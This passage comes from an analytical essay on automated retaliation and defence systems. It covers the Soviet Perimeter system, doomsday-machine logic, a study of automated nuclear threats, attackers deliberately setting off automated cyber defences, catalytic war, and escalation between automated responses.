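Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In Hoffman's account, the officers decided whether to launch. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist, reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 Wired article that drew on American defence documents and interviews with former Soviet officials, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarised Thompson's finding by saying that authority to retaliate passed to one man in a hidden bunker. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote that the system assessed the situation and made decisions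 independently, according to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* on Russian Defense Policy, a blog that translates Russian military news.

| Account | Stated evidence | What the bunker crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | Interviews with Russian designers and operators, with key details confirmed by American officials | Carries out mechanical procedures |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Interviews, including with Yarynich, and a Soviet official's papers | Decides whether to launch |
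| Thompson, 2009 | Interviews with former Soviet officials, and American defence documents | Receives the authority to launch |
| Timoshenko | None given | Not mentioned |

Hoffman and Thompson probably deserve the most weight, but they aren't independent, because both interviewed Yarynich. If he was wrong about the crew, both accounts would be wrong. Hoffman's book is unusually well documented on the arms race in general because he used Soviet papers from Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. But his description of how the crew would behave relies on what people told him.

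Blair's account may not contradict theirs, since a crew whose job was mechanical could still refuse to do it. Timoshenko's version is the weakest, because he doesn't say how he knows. Russian Defense Policy also notes that designers may have considered the explosion sensors but never built them into the system. In that case, Perimeter would have been little more than a very robust radio network, with people making all the judgements.

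People in the bunker, then, could most likely have withheld the launch, but it is less clear whether they would have. Hoffman thought that well-drilled officers would "naturally push the button" once the conditions were met. Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought that they might refuse, since retaliation would be pointless if half the globe was already destroyed. Armies generally train crews to follow procedures, and these officers would have had little information beyond the system's output. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also free to overrule their system.

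### What outsiders know about it today

Blair wrote in 1993 that the system still existed and that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. Timoshenko claimed that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 under American pressure, as part of an arms control treaty. Russian Defense Policy marked the treaty detail as doubtful. Later statements contradict him. Sergei Karakaev, then commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. Yesin said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved.

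Karakaev's statement is the strongest evidence because he was in command when he made it, while Yesin had left his post at the main staff 22 years before he spoke. But a commander has good reason to claim that such a system works, and neither man gave details that anyone could check. Perimeter is probably still in service in some form, but outsiders don't know whether it has the same sensors, conditions and crew.

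### Why it might have been safe to wait

Perimeter's sensors looked for explosions, not missiles in flight, so none of the four false warnings described earlier would have set it off.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter also made a hasty launch less likely. A leader warned of incoming missiles no longer had to choose between launching at once and perhaps losing the chance to retaliate. He could switch Perimeter on and wait. He could switch it off if the warning was false, and if the warning was true, retaliation would follow even if he was dead. Switching it on was therefore reversible, like starting the engines of the American bombers.

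Suppose, for illustration, that a leader thinks losing the ability to retaliate would be nine times as bad as launching on a false alarm, so C = 1 and L = 9. Under the earlier decision rule, he should launch if the warning is more than 10% likely to be real. If he is 90% confident that Perimeter would retaliate for him, L falls to 0.9 and the threshold rises to about 53%. If he is only 50% confident, the threshold rises only to about 18%. The calming effect therefore depends on how much he trusts the system.

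Only a few people could have had that trust, because the system was secret even within the Soviet Union. They also needed time to switch it on, and a surprise attack, which they feared most, might have killed them first. Beudot describes Perimeter as permanently on alert, which would solve this problem, but Blair says the General Staff had to activate it.

Yarynich's two claims are also in tension. The crew was a safeguard only if it might refuse to launch, but that possibility made retaliation less certain. Leaders might have been content with a crew that would probably launch, but it would have been a weak safeguard.

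There is hardly any historical evidence to test the claim. Perimeter came into service more than a year after Petrov's false alarm. Two months later Mikhail Gorbachev became leader, and relations with the United States began to improve. The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 is the best case, since by all these accounts Perimeter was on duty. Yeltsin did not launch, which is what Yarynich would have predicted, but nobody has shown that Perimeter influenced him.

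Soviet leaders may not have needed Perimeter in order to wait. Beudot writes that their policy before Perimeter was launch on warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, also describes a launch-on-warning strike as the main option in Soviet doctrine. But in 2019, Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, published a post whose title states that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. If that is right, Perimeter made an existing plan to wait more reliable rather than replacing a more dangerous plan.

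### A deterrent that the enemy didn't know about

Retaliation deters an attack only if the attacker expects it. An American planner who hoped to paralyse the Soviet Union by killing its leaders would have had less reason to try if he had known about Perimeter. But according to Timoshenko, the United States learned of the system from one of its developers in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. While decapitation was a serious fear, Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders but probably did little to deter Americans.

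Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had already satirised this mistake. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet announced it when an American general orders an unauthorised attack.

Soviet leaders may have kept the system secret because an enemy who knew the location of the bunker or the radio station could have attacked it first, and one who knew the exact conditions could have looked for ways to prevent them from being met. But they could have announced that the system existed without explaining how it worked. Russia has since come closer to this. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an argument on social media. Trump then said that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

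The United States had similar arrangements. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's, but officers, rather than sensors, judged whether they were met. Blair wanted both countries to give up such arrangements. He thought the risk of Perimeter launching by accident was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

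### One explosion and a dead line

Suppose the General Staff switched Perimeter on in a crisis and one nuclear weapon then exploded on Soviet soil, perhaps because of an accident with a Soviet warhead or an unauthorised launch. If it exploded in Siberia, the line to Moscow would probably stay open and the leaders would decide what to do. If it exploded in Moscow, it could meet both remaining conditions at once, because the sensors would detect it and it might destroy the General Staff's communications.

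The two conditions, an explosion and a lost line to the General Staff, are not independent checks, because an explosion can also cut the line. Suppose the chance of an accidental explosion during a month-long crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the line is down for unrelated reasons 0.1% of the time. If the two were independent, the chance of both at once would be 1 in 10 million. If instead half of such explosions cut the line, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, or 500 times higher. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the second check adds little protection against a false trigger when the explosion is in the capital.

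The crew would then be the only remaining safeguard. Yarynich expected them to refuse to launch because half the globe would already be destroyed, but that reason would not apply after a single explosion. They would have a better reason, the one Petrov had in 1983, which is that a real American attack would be much larger. But Petrov could see how many missiles his warning system had reported, and it isn't clear whether Perimeter's sensors could show the crew how many warheads had exploded or only that there had been an explosion.

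Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what might happen if countries feared that a rival's artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could disable their nuclear weapons. More of them might then adopt systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. Unlike Perimeter, these systems would not check for explosions before launching, so a long enough power cut at headquarters could start a war. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous and are not sure that advanced AI would make anyone adopt them.

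### Kahn's doomsday machine

The idea that a machine could make a nuclear threat more believable is older than Perimeter. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. It would set them off automatically if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn wanted to show the absurdity of the orthodox view that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable, rather than to recommend such a machine.

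The machine illustrates a real problem with nuclear threats. If a country threatens to destroy an enemy that would have enough surviving weapons to destroy it in return, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the enemy may doubt that any leader would do it. The enemy may also doubt a threat to retaliate, since retaliation can't bring back the people who have already died. Yarynich's officers had found the same flaw when they asked what the point would be. A machine that nobody can call off makes the threat believable because it would retaliate whether or not there was any reason to.

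Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it happen, and the two crash if both do it.

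A threat must also leave the enemy a safe way to give in. Let r be the probability that the machine launches if the enemy crosses a forbidden line, and s the probability that it launches even if the enemy doesn't. Let D be the damage from a launch, and V what the enemy would lose by giving way. The enemy does better to give way if:

(r − s) × D > V

Automation may raise r by removing the leader who would lose his nerve, but it may also raise s, because machines make mistakes. If it raises both equally, the enemy has no more reason to give way than before. But if giving way would end the crisis and the machine would then be switched off, a high risk of accidents becomes a reason to give way quickly.

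Perimeter was much milder than Kahn's machine. It used ordinary weapons, leaders could switch it off, and it probably left the final decision to a human. It also backed up the already fairly believable threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the country itself.

### Testing automated threats on British MPs

In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes other, less believable threats more effective. Russia is the aggressor in their scenario, so it concerns coercion rather than defence. They described the results for a general audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

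The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Everyone in the study first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled form, he ordered the Russian military to do this. In the automated form, an AI system would launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

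There were three studies:

- In September 2023, 800 British citizens took part. Each saw the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 citizens took part in a repeat of the study. Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, because it might have exaggerated the difference.
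- In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament took part. Because there were so few of them, each saw both threats, in random order.

Automation made the public more likely to believe the threat. In the first study, people who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled version. The 2026 article gives an increase of more than 13 points, which probably comes from the second study. MPs were about 9 points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people among 117 MPs.

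The other results were weaker. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both versions. In the second public study, automation made the threat more believable but had no statistically significant effect on whether people would give way. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest.

Making a nuclear threat explicit affected the public more than automating it did. In the first study, 35% of people thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, so a country that makes such threats may later face a better-armed opponent.

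MPs gave way more readily to a threat they found no more believable, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some MPs preferred to avoid the worst outcome because they were less certain of their estimates for a new technology and because nobody can reason with a computer. MPs might also have thought it easier to justify to voters why they backed down if an unprecedented machine was involved. The study wasn't designed to show which explanation is right.

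The public's fear of accidents makes the results harder to interpret. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO kept to the conditions, by more than 13 points. It raised the perceived chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line by about as much. In the formula above, r and s rose together, so people had no more reason to give way, yet 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% without automation. They may have assumed that backing down would end the danger, or they may have found the machine frightening.

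The study's biggest weakness as a guide to real crises is that participants were told the system was switched on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that it would be very hard to prove. A state is unlikely to reveal its software, because an enemy could look for flaws in it. It would also be tempted to bluff, since pretending to have the machine might frighten the enemy without risking an accidental launch. Still, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an enemy may hesitate if it thinks there is a reasonable chance the machine exists.

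The imagined Russian machine would be far more dangerous than Perimeter, which required both a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership. The imagined machine required only a sensor reading that showed NATO aircraft or missiles, so it combined the false-alarm risk of launch on warning with a much lower threshold for nuclear war.

Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems and to practise responding to one. They also recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, so that fear of decapitation doesn't push them into automation as it did the Soviet Union. Stronger forces would not dissuade a state that wanted such a system to protect a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest threatening economic sanctions against any country caught building one, but Russia was already under heavy sanctions.

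## Triggers that an attacker can pull

A government that announces an automatic threat, like the hypothetical Russian one in Schwartz and Horowitz's study, also tells its enemies what would trigger it. An enemy who knows the trigger can set off the response on purpose, so that the defence does the damage, or keep an attack just below the threshold and meet no response. Much milder automated systems have the same problem.

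An attacker can benefit from setting off a defence even when the response hurts nobody. In its raids on Ukraine, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones with armed ones, partly so that air defences waste missiles on the decoys. Decoys can also use up an automatic gun's ammunition. A Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds, which last about 20 seconds at its full rate of fire. If it fired for two seconds at each target, ten cheap decoys arriving before a real missile would empty it.

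American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people with money to hide stay below the trigger by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and banks now also look for suspicious series of small deposits. Computer intruders can similarly avoid triggers by using valid passwords and approved software instead of malware.

Moving the threshold can't solve both problems, because a lower one leaves attackers less room underneath but is easier to set off.

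### Eighteen locked accounts

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how an attacker could turn Defender's automatic attack disruption against its owner. Enriquez, then a student at the SANS Institute, built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder's activity across several of them. According to CSO Online, once Defender was confident enough that an attack was under way, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could use the network's user directory.

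Enriquez attributes this to such software acting on evidence of an attack without consistently considering how its responses will affect the whole organisation. The harm of a mistaken response, C in the earlier decision rule, therefore grows as the software acts. Locking one account out of 18 does little harm, but locking the last account that can unlock the others does a great deal, even if the evidence against it is no weaker.

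The test covered one product and only eighteen accounts, which might be one team in a large company. The simulated intruder was active on several of those accounts, so the test assumed a fairly successful break-in. Prinos and Brush saw almost the opposite result in their tests, where Defender left the administrators' accounts alone. Enriquez's result therefore shows that a total lockout can happen, but not how often it would happen in a working company.

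He also described a real incident from the spring of 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Nobody had told the analysts that these actions were automatic, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an intruder moving through the network. They called in the security leadership for an emergency before they realised that Defender was the cause. Defender had correctly detected the stolen password, but an attacker who provokes a wrong response can expect to cause even more confusion. Clearly labelling every automatic action would have avoided much of the confusion without slowing Defender down.

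Microsoft wouldn't comment on the paper, but it advises customers to keep the feature on because even a few more minutes can let an intruder do serious damage. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, thinks such tools matter most for understaffed security teams, but he warned that attackers can use badly configured ones to lock out administrators and delay the response. Both pieces of advice are reasonable but hard to combine, because a company without enough security staff is also the least likely to have tuned the software.

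### An objection from 1998

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, made the same objection to an earlier generation of products. Intrusion detection software watched network traffic for signs of attack, and some products also responded by closing a connection or blocking the sender. The software could not always tell who had sent the traffic, so an attacker could make it block an innocent sender, even one the company depended on, by faking an attack that seemed to come from that sender.

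Ptacek and Newsham noticed that the damage depended on how strong the reaction was. A product that only closed suspicious connections could close legitimate ones by mistake, but would rarely cut off a whole network. Blocking all traffic from a suspect site was better at stopping real attacks, but it let an attacker who fooled the product do much more harm. They concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic reaction, because anyone can fake them.

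They also tested four of the most popular products and found that an attacker could make each one miss an attack. Those products are long obsolete. Defender combines many more kinds of evidence, which should make it harder to fool, but it can also do far more than software that closes a single connection.

### Striking back at the wrong country

An automatic response that reaches into other people's computers can harm outsiders as well as its owner. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, told Wired magazine about a program called MonsterMind. It would look for traffic patterns that suggested a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the magazine's description of the program's new ability, which was to "automatically fire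 back, with no human involvement".

Zetter (2014), also in Wired, called the details of the NSA program scant. The NSA declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the program was still "in the works". Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA finished it or that it ever struck anyone.

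Attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so the apparent source of an attack may be innocent. Snowden imagined someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States striking back at a Russian hospital.

Under the decision rule, blocking and striking back need different evidence. Suppose the software is 99% sure that an attack is real but only 60% sure where it comes from. Blocking the traffic requires only that the attack be real, so the machine can be 99% confident in blocking. Striking back also requires the source to be right, which lowers its confidence to about 59% (0.99 × 0.6). If hitting an innocent hospital would do four times as much harm as a successful counterattack would prevent, the threshold for striking back is 80%, so the machine should block the attack but not strike back. An enemy trying to provoke a strike would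 also work hard to make the false source convincing, so the 60% figure would itself be unreliable.

Snowden also said an intelligence officer had told him that in 2012 NSA hackers tried to install spying software on a central router in Syria, accidentally disabled it and cut the country off from the internet. If that is true, specialists who had chosen their target and timing still did far more damage than they intended. An automated system striking back at an unfamiliar computer would have less time to prepare.

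Snowden also objected on privacy grounds, because the NSA would have to intercept all traffic entering the country to recognise the attacks in it. Gathering better evidence for an automatic response often requires more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong.

### A price pushed past a threshold

Traders can profit directly from setting off automatic rules. Neil Phillips, co-founder of the London hedge fund Glen Point Capital, had bought an option that would pay $20 million if the price of a dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand before early January 2018. On 26 December 2017, when few people were trading, he had a bank sell about $725 million for rand in less than an hour. The rate dropped just below 12.50 and he stopped selling.

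Phillips received rand for the $725 million he sold, so he lost only the difference between a normal price and the worse one he got by selling in a hurry. If that difference was 0.5%, an illustrative figure, he lost about $3.6 million, much less than the payment. His messages to the bank showed what he was trying to do, and in October 2023 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud.

The same method would not work against the American market-wide circuit breaker, because no single trader has enough money to push the shares of the 500 largest companies down by 7%. It works best in a thinly traded market, and attackers can choose the moment when trading is thinnest. The law also helps deter market attackers, because banks keep records and the person who gains from the trigger is easy to identify. Computer intruders can hide much better, and a government that faked a military attack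 would hope never to be identified.

### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried about a nuclear version of Snowden's example, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two other countries. They called this *catalytic war*, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. No catalytic war has happened, but the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*.

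The article is a short version of Johnson (2021), *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, which acknowledges that many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, partly because terrorists were unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. Johnson answers that they may no longer need one, because they could tamper with the information on which nuclear powers base their decisions. In one of his fictional scenarios, a third party floods the internet with false satellite images of a country's mobile missiles on the move during a crisis. The country's rival can't tell whether the images are real and attacks first. In another, a third party attacks the computers of two countries at once and makes each believe the other is responsible. Launch on warning makes such deceptions more dangerous because it leaves leaders less time to find out who was behind them.

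A third party might even cause this by accident. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* points out that a country in a nuclear confrontation could blame its opponent for someone else's operation. It could also mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attempt to disable them.

The best real example is a false news report from 2016, which claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was false. The hoax fooled a senior minister, but it was much less frightening than the scenarios because it led only to a tweet and there was plenty of time to correct it.

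An automatic response could remove that time. Perimeter's conditions, for instance, did not show who had caused an explosion. If a third party had smuggled a bomb into Moscow while the system was switched on, perhaps only the officers in the bunker could have stopped a retaliation against the wrong country. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would need signs of missiles in flight, which are harder to fake. But if a submarine fired a missile from the open ocean, the sensors tracking it would not show which of several countries had launched it.

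### Limiting the damage from one trigger

A cap on how much a machine may do before it has to ask a person limits the damage from a false trigger, whoever caused it. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and a manager who can approve further lockouts within 15 minutes. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare a false trigger that flags every account with a real intruder who controls 50.

| Automatic limit | Accounts lost to the false trigger | Hostile accounts still active until the manager approves |
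|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 accounts | 100 | 0 |
| 20 accounts | 20 | 30 |
| 5 accounts | 5 | 45 |

A limit of 100 does not slow the response to this intruder, and it prevents 90% of the damage from the false trigger. Lower limits slow the defence in large intrusions, when speed matters most. An attacker may also be able to use up a limit. Ptacek and Newsham described reactive systems that could store only so many blocking rules, so an attacker could exhaust them with fake attacks and leave none for the real one. A limit is therefore safest if reaching it immediately alerts a person, and if the machine acts first on the warnings with the strongest evidence.

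Companies can also exclude particular accounts from automatic lockouts, as Microsoft allows. One protected administrator account would have let Enriquez unlock the other 17. But an intruder who steals that account will face only human defenders, and may do a lot of damage before they respond. The company can reduce this risk by using the account only in emergencies, so that any login is suspicious enough to wake someone up.

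Letting a restriction expire automatically doesn't delay the initial response, and it works even when everyone who could reverse the restriction is locked out. However, an attacker can wait for the restriction to end or trigger it again. Expiry suits isolated devices better than locked accounts, because a thief may still have the password. Unlocking an account automatically would therefore have to come with a forced password change.

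Some responses should probably never be automated. Someone who fooled MonsterMind into blocking traffic could interrupt communications between two countries, but officials could restore them the same day. If MonsterMind could also attack foreign computers, someone could trick it into damaging a hospital's systems, and an expiry date on the response would not undo that damage.

### Making a false attack harder to stage

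Requiring a second sensor to agree protects well against accidents but less well against an enemy, because the low odds of a joint error hold only if nobody is causing the errors. The two invented detectors described earlier would both give a false alarm by chance only about once in 100 million days. But if an enemy has a 10% chance of fooling each one, a single attempt has a 1% chance of fooling both, which is a million times the probability of an accidental joint false alarm on any given day.

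Sources that seem independent may also have the same author. In 2014 people in a Louisiana parish received a false text message warning of toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical factory. Fake news outlets repeated the story, and someone posted a video of the supposed explosion. The Modern War Institute suggests using social media as an independent check on governments' assessments in a crisis, but its own scenario begins with a third party flooding social media with fakes.

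Corroboration works best when each source would have to be faked in a different way. To fool a heat-sensing satellite and a radar together, an enemy would have to launch a real rocket or break into two military systems. But waiting for the second source delays the response. In a nuclear attack, it takes several more minutes for radar to pick up the missiles. At QNET, Defender needed less than two minutes to compare its alerts, which is fast enough against most intruders.

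Keeping the threshold secret doesn't slow the response, but such secrets don't last. Anyone can buy a commercial security product and experiment with it on a private network, as Enriquez did. Stock exchanges have to publish their thresholds so that traders can prepare for a halt, and a nuclear trigger deters only those who know about it.

Varying the threshold is more promising against attackers who stay just below it. Suppose software raises an alarm when an account copies more than 1,000 files in an hour. An intruder who knows this can copy 990 an hour indefinitely. If the software instead picks a random threshold between 600 and 1,400 every hour, the same intruder has about a 49% chance of exceeding it in any hour and will almost certainly do so within five. To stay safe, the intruder must copy fewer than 600 files an hour, so the theft takes about 65% longer. However, more employees will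 set off the alarm in the hours when the threshold is low. Varying the threshold also does not stop someone who wants to set off the alarm, since that person can copy 2,000 files.

### When the false trigger is worth more than the attack

Whether an attacker will fake an attack to trigger an automated response depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who gets a network shut down loses access to the data, and isolating a laptop that the intruder controls mostly hurts the intruder. Extortionists also gain little, because they can't charge for undoing a lockout that the company can undo itself. Locking out the administrators could buy them time, though. Saboteurs have more reason to fake an attack, because they want disruption.

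Suppose a saboteur could stop a company's work for ten days by a successful attack. Without automatic isolation the attack succeeds 60% of the time, so the company should expect to lose six days. With isolation it succeeds only 20% of the time, for an expected loss of two days. The saboteur can also try to fool the isolation system into shutting down the company, which works half the time. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how long the company takes to recover from a false shutdown:

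- If recovery takes one day, the false trigger costs the company half a day on average. The saboteur does better with the real attack.
- If it takes five days, the false trigger costs two and a half days and becomes the better choice. The company is still better off than the six days it would have lost without automation.
- If it takes 20 days, the false trigger costs ten days, and the company would have been safer without the system.

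Below the break-even point of 12 days, automation helps the company even though it gives the saboteur a new option. A defender can test this by comparing the most damage the machine could do on false evidence with the damage attackers could already do without it. Letting the machine lock a few accounts passes easily, but letting it disconnect a whole carmaker might fail, judging by the shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover.

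An attacker gains most from fooling an automated defence when the defence has much more power than the attacker. An attacker who already controls an administrator's account gains nothing this way, because they can disable the other accounts directly. But if an attacker with a few ordinary accounts can make the defence lock out the administrator, they have done something those accounts would not allow.

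A small country or an armed group could never destroy a great power by itself, but in a nuclear crisis it might lead another great power to try by faking an attack. People in the chain of command make this harder, because the attacker has to deceive them as well as the sensors, and they may ask who stands to gain. Capping the size of the automated response would help little, because even one nuclear missile fired at the wrong country could start the war the attacker wanted.

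## Automated responses that set each other off

One automated defence can also trigger another, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In June 1980 a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines. Nothing came of it, but suppose the Soviet Union had owned a machine that put its missiles on alert whenever American bombers prepared to take off, and the United States had owned one that launched the bombers whenever Soviet missiles went on alert. The chip could then have set off both machines, although each was meant to defend its country.

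### How one false alarm becomes several actions

Suppose country A's system acts on a false alarm. Country B's system detects the action and answers it with probability b. If B answers, A's system answers back with probability a, and so on until one of them doesn't respond. The average number of actions, counting A's mistake, is:

1 + b + ab + ab² + a²b² + … = (1 + b) / (1 − ab)

If each side responds to half of the other's actions, one false alarm leads to an average of two actions (1.5/0.75). At a response rate of 90% the average is ten (1.9/0.19), and at 99% it is 100. The same increase in the response rate therefore adds more actions when both sides already respond to nearly everything.

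Chain lengths vary a lot around these averages. At 90%, 10% of chains stop after A's first mistake, but 39% reach ten actions or more. At 50%, one chain in 512 gets that far.

The formula leaves out time. If each reply takes two hours because ministers have to meet, ten actions take most of a day, and somebody may work out what happened and telephone the other side. If each reply takes two seconds, the exchange is over in about 20 seconds. The formula also keeps a and b fixed, but in a real crisis they might rise as people became frightened, or fall as the mistake became obvious.

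Its most serious omission is that it counts actions without measuring them, and each response may be larger than the last.

### Replies that grow

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed and watched the price reach $23.7 million. A book starting at $100 would reach that price in about 52 rounds.

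The same thing can happen with force if each side tries to hit back harder. Suppose each side answers with probability p, and each reply is g times as large as the action before it. The average total force, measured in units of the first action, is 1/(1 − pg), provided pg is less than 1. If p is 0.5 and each reply is 1.5 times as large as the action before it, the average total is 4, compared with 2 if replies stay the same size. If each reply is twice as large, pg equals 1 and the average total has no limit, even though the average number of actions is still two. Only one chain in 1,024 gets past the tenth action, but in those chains the eleventh action is 1,024 times as large as the first. Real arsenals run out, so the total would have a limit, but with nuclear weapons that limit is very high.

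An exchange between Israel, Iran and Syria in February 2018 escalated in this way, although people ordered most of it. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, so Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened, which was possible only because events moved slowly enough for diplomacy.

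### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The chain described so far starts with an action, but Schelling showed that two sides can make each other more dangerous before either acts. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

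Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on each other if both people were rational, and at first answered no. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. The break-even point is 50%. Below it, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger, and above it both attack at once.

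In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained that the danger can grow gradually if people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation, because each becomes more nervous on seeing the other's nervousness. It can also grow gradually if a group decides by vote, since a greater fear of attack wins more votes for attacking first. Gradual growth is harder to explain when a single rational leader decides, because he either attacks or doesn't. Schelling's solution was to add an imperfect warning system. The leader can make the system a little more sensitive, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed attacks. Any of those false alarms might lead to a launch, so the rival is in more danger and has reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

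The process settles down only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, the same condition as for ab in the chain of actions. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of a mistaken launch rises by a point, the other side's rises by half a point in response. A shock that adds one point to the first side's chance then ends up adding about 1.3 points. If each side reacts with 0.9 of a point, the shock ends up adding about 5.3. If each reacts point for point, the process never settles. In this chain, the sides react by changing software settings and standing orders, perhaps over months, which makes both more likely to respond when a false alarm does occur.

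Schelling worked out that both sides would be better off if they agreed to be less sensitive to warnings. But neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because sensitivity depends largely on how officers will interpret evidence. He suggested changes that each side can see, such as better warning equipment and forces poorly suited to surprise attack. A rich country might even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since the enemy's false alarms endanger both countries.

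### A premium on haste

Schelling objected to weapons that have to act fast because each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. If A's missiles will be useless unless A launches them within minutes, A has reason to launch on weak evidence. B knows that, so B has reason to launch even sooner. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted on the book-notes website Athenarium, he wrote that technology which rewards haste in a crisis rewards war itself.

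His historical example is the summer of 1914. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints passages in which he describes how European armies planned to reach their borders by rail within days. Their timetables were so complicated that stopping part-way would have left an army in chaos. A country prepared to defend itself by the same steps it would take to attack, so each mobilisation was a warning to its neighbours. Russia could have mobilised against Austria alone, but then it couldn't easily have switched to full mobilisation if Germany attacked. Historians still argue about how much the timetables contributed to the war, but the plans are a good example of pre-delegation that was hard to reverse, carried out by railway clerks rather than software.

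A side whose forces can survive an attack has less need to act quickly. The earlier decision rule explains why that side can wait, and Schelling added that its enemy can wait too. If B knows that A won't fire on an ambiguous radar reading, B has less reason to fear a sudden launch after an accident. Schelling reduced the rule to "When in doubt, wait", which works best if both sides can follow it.

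### The flash-war argument

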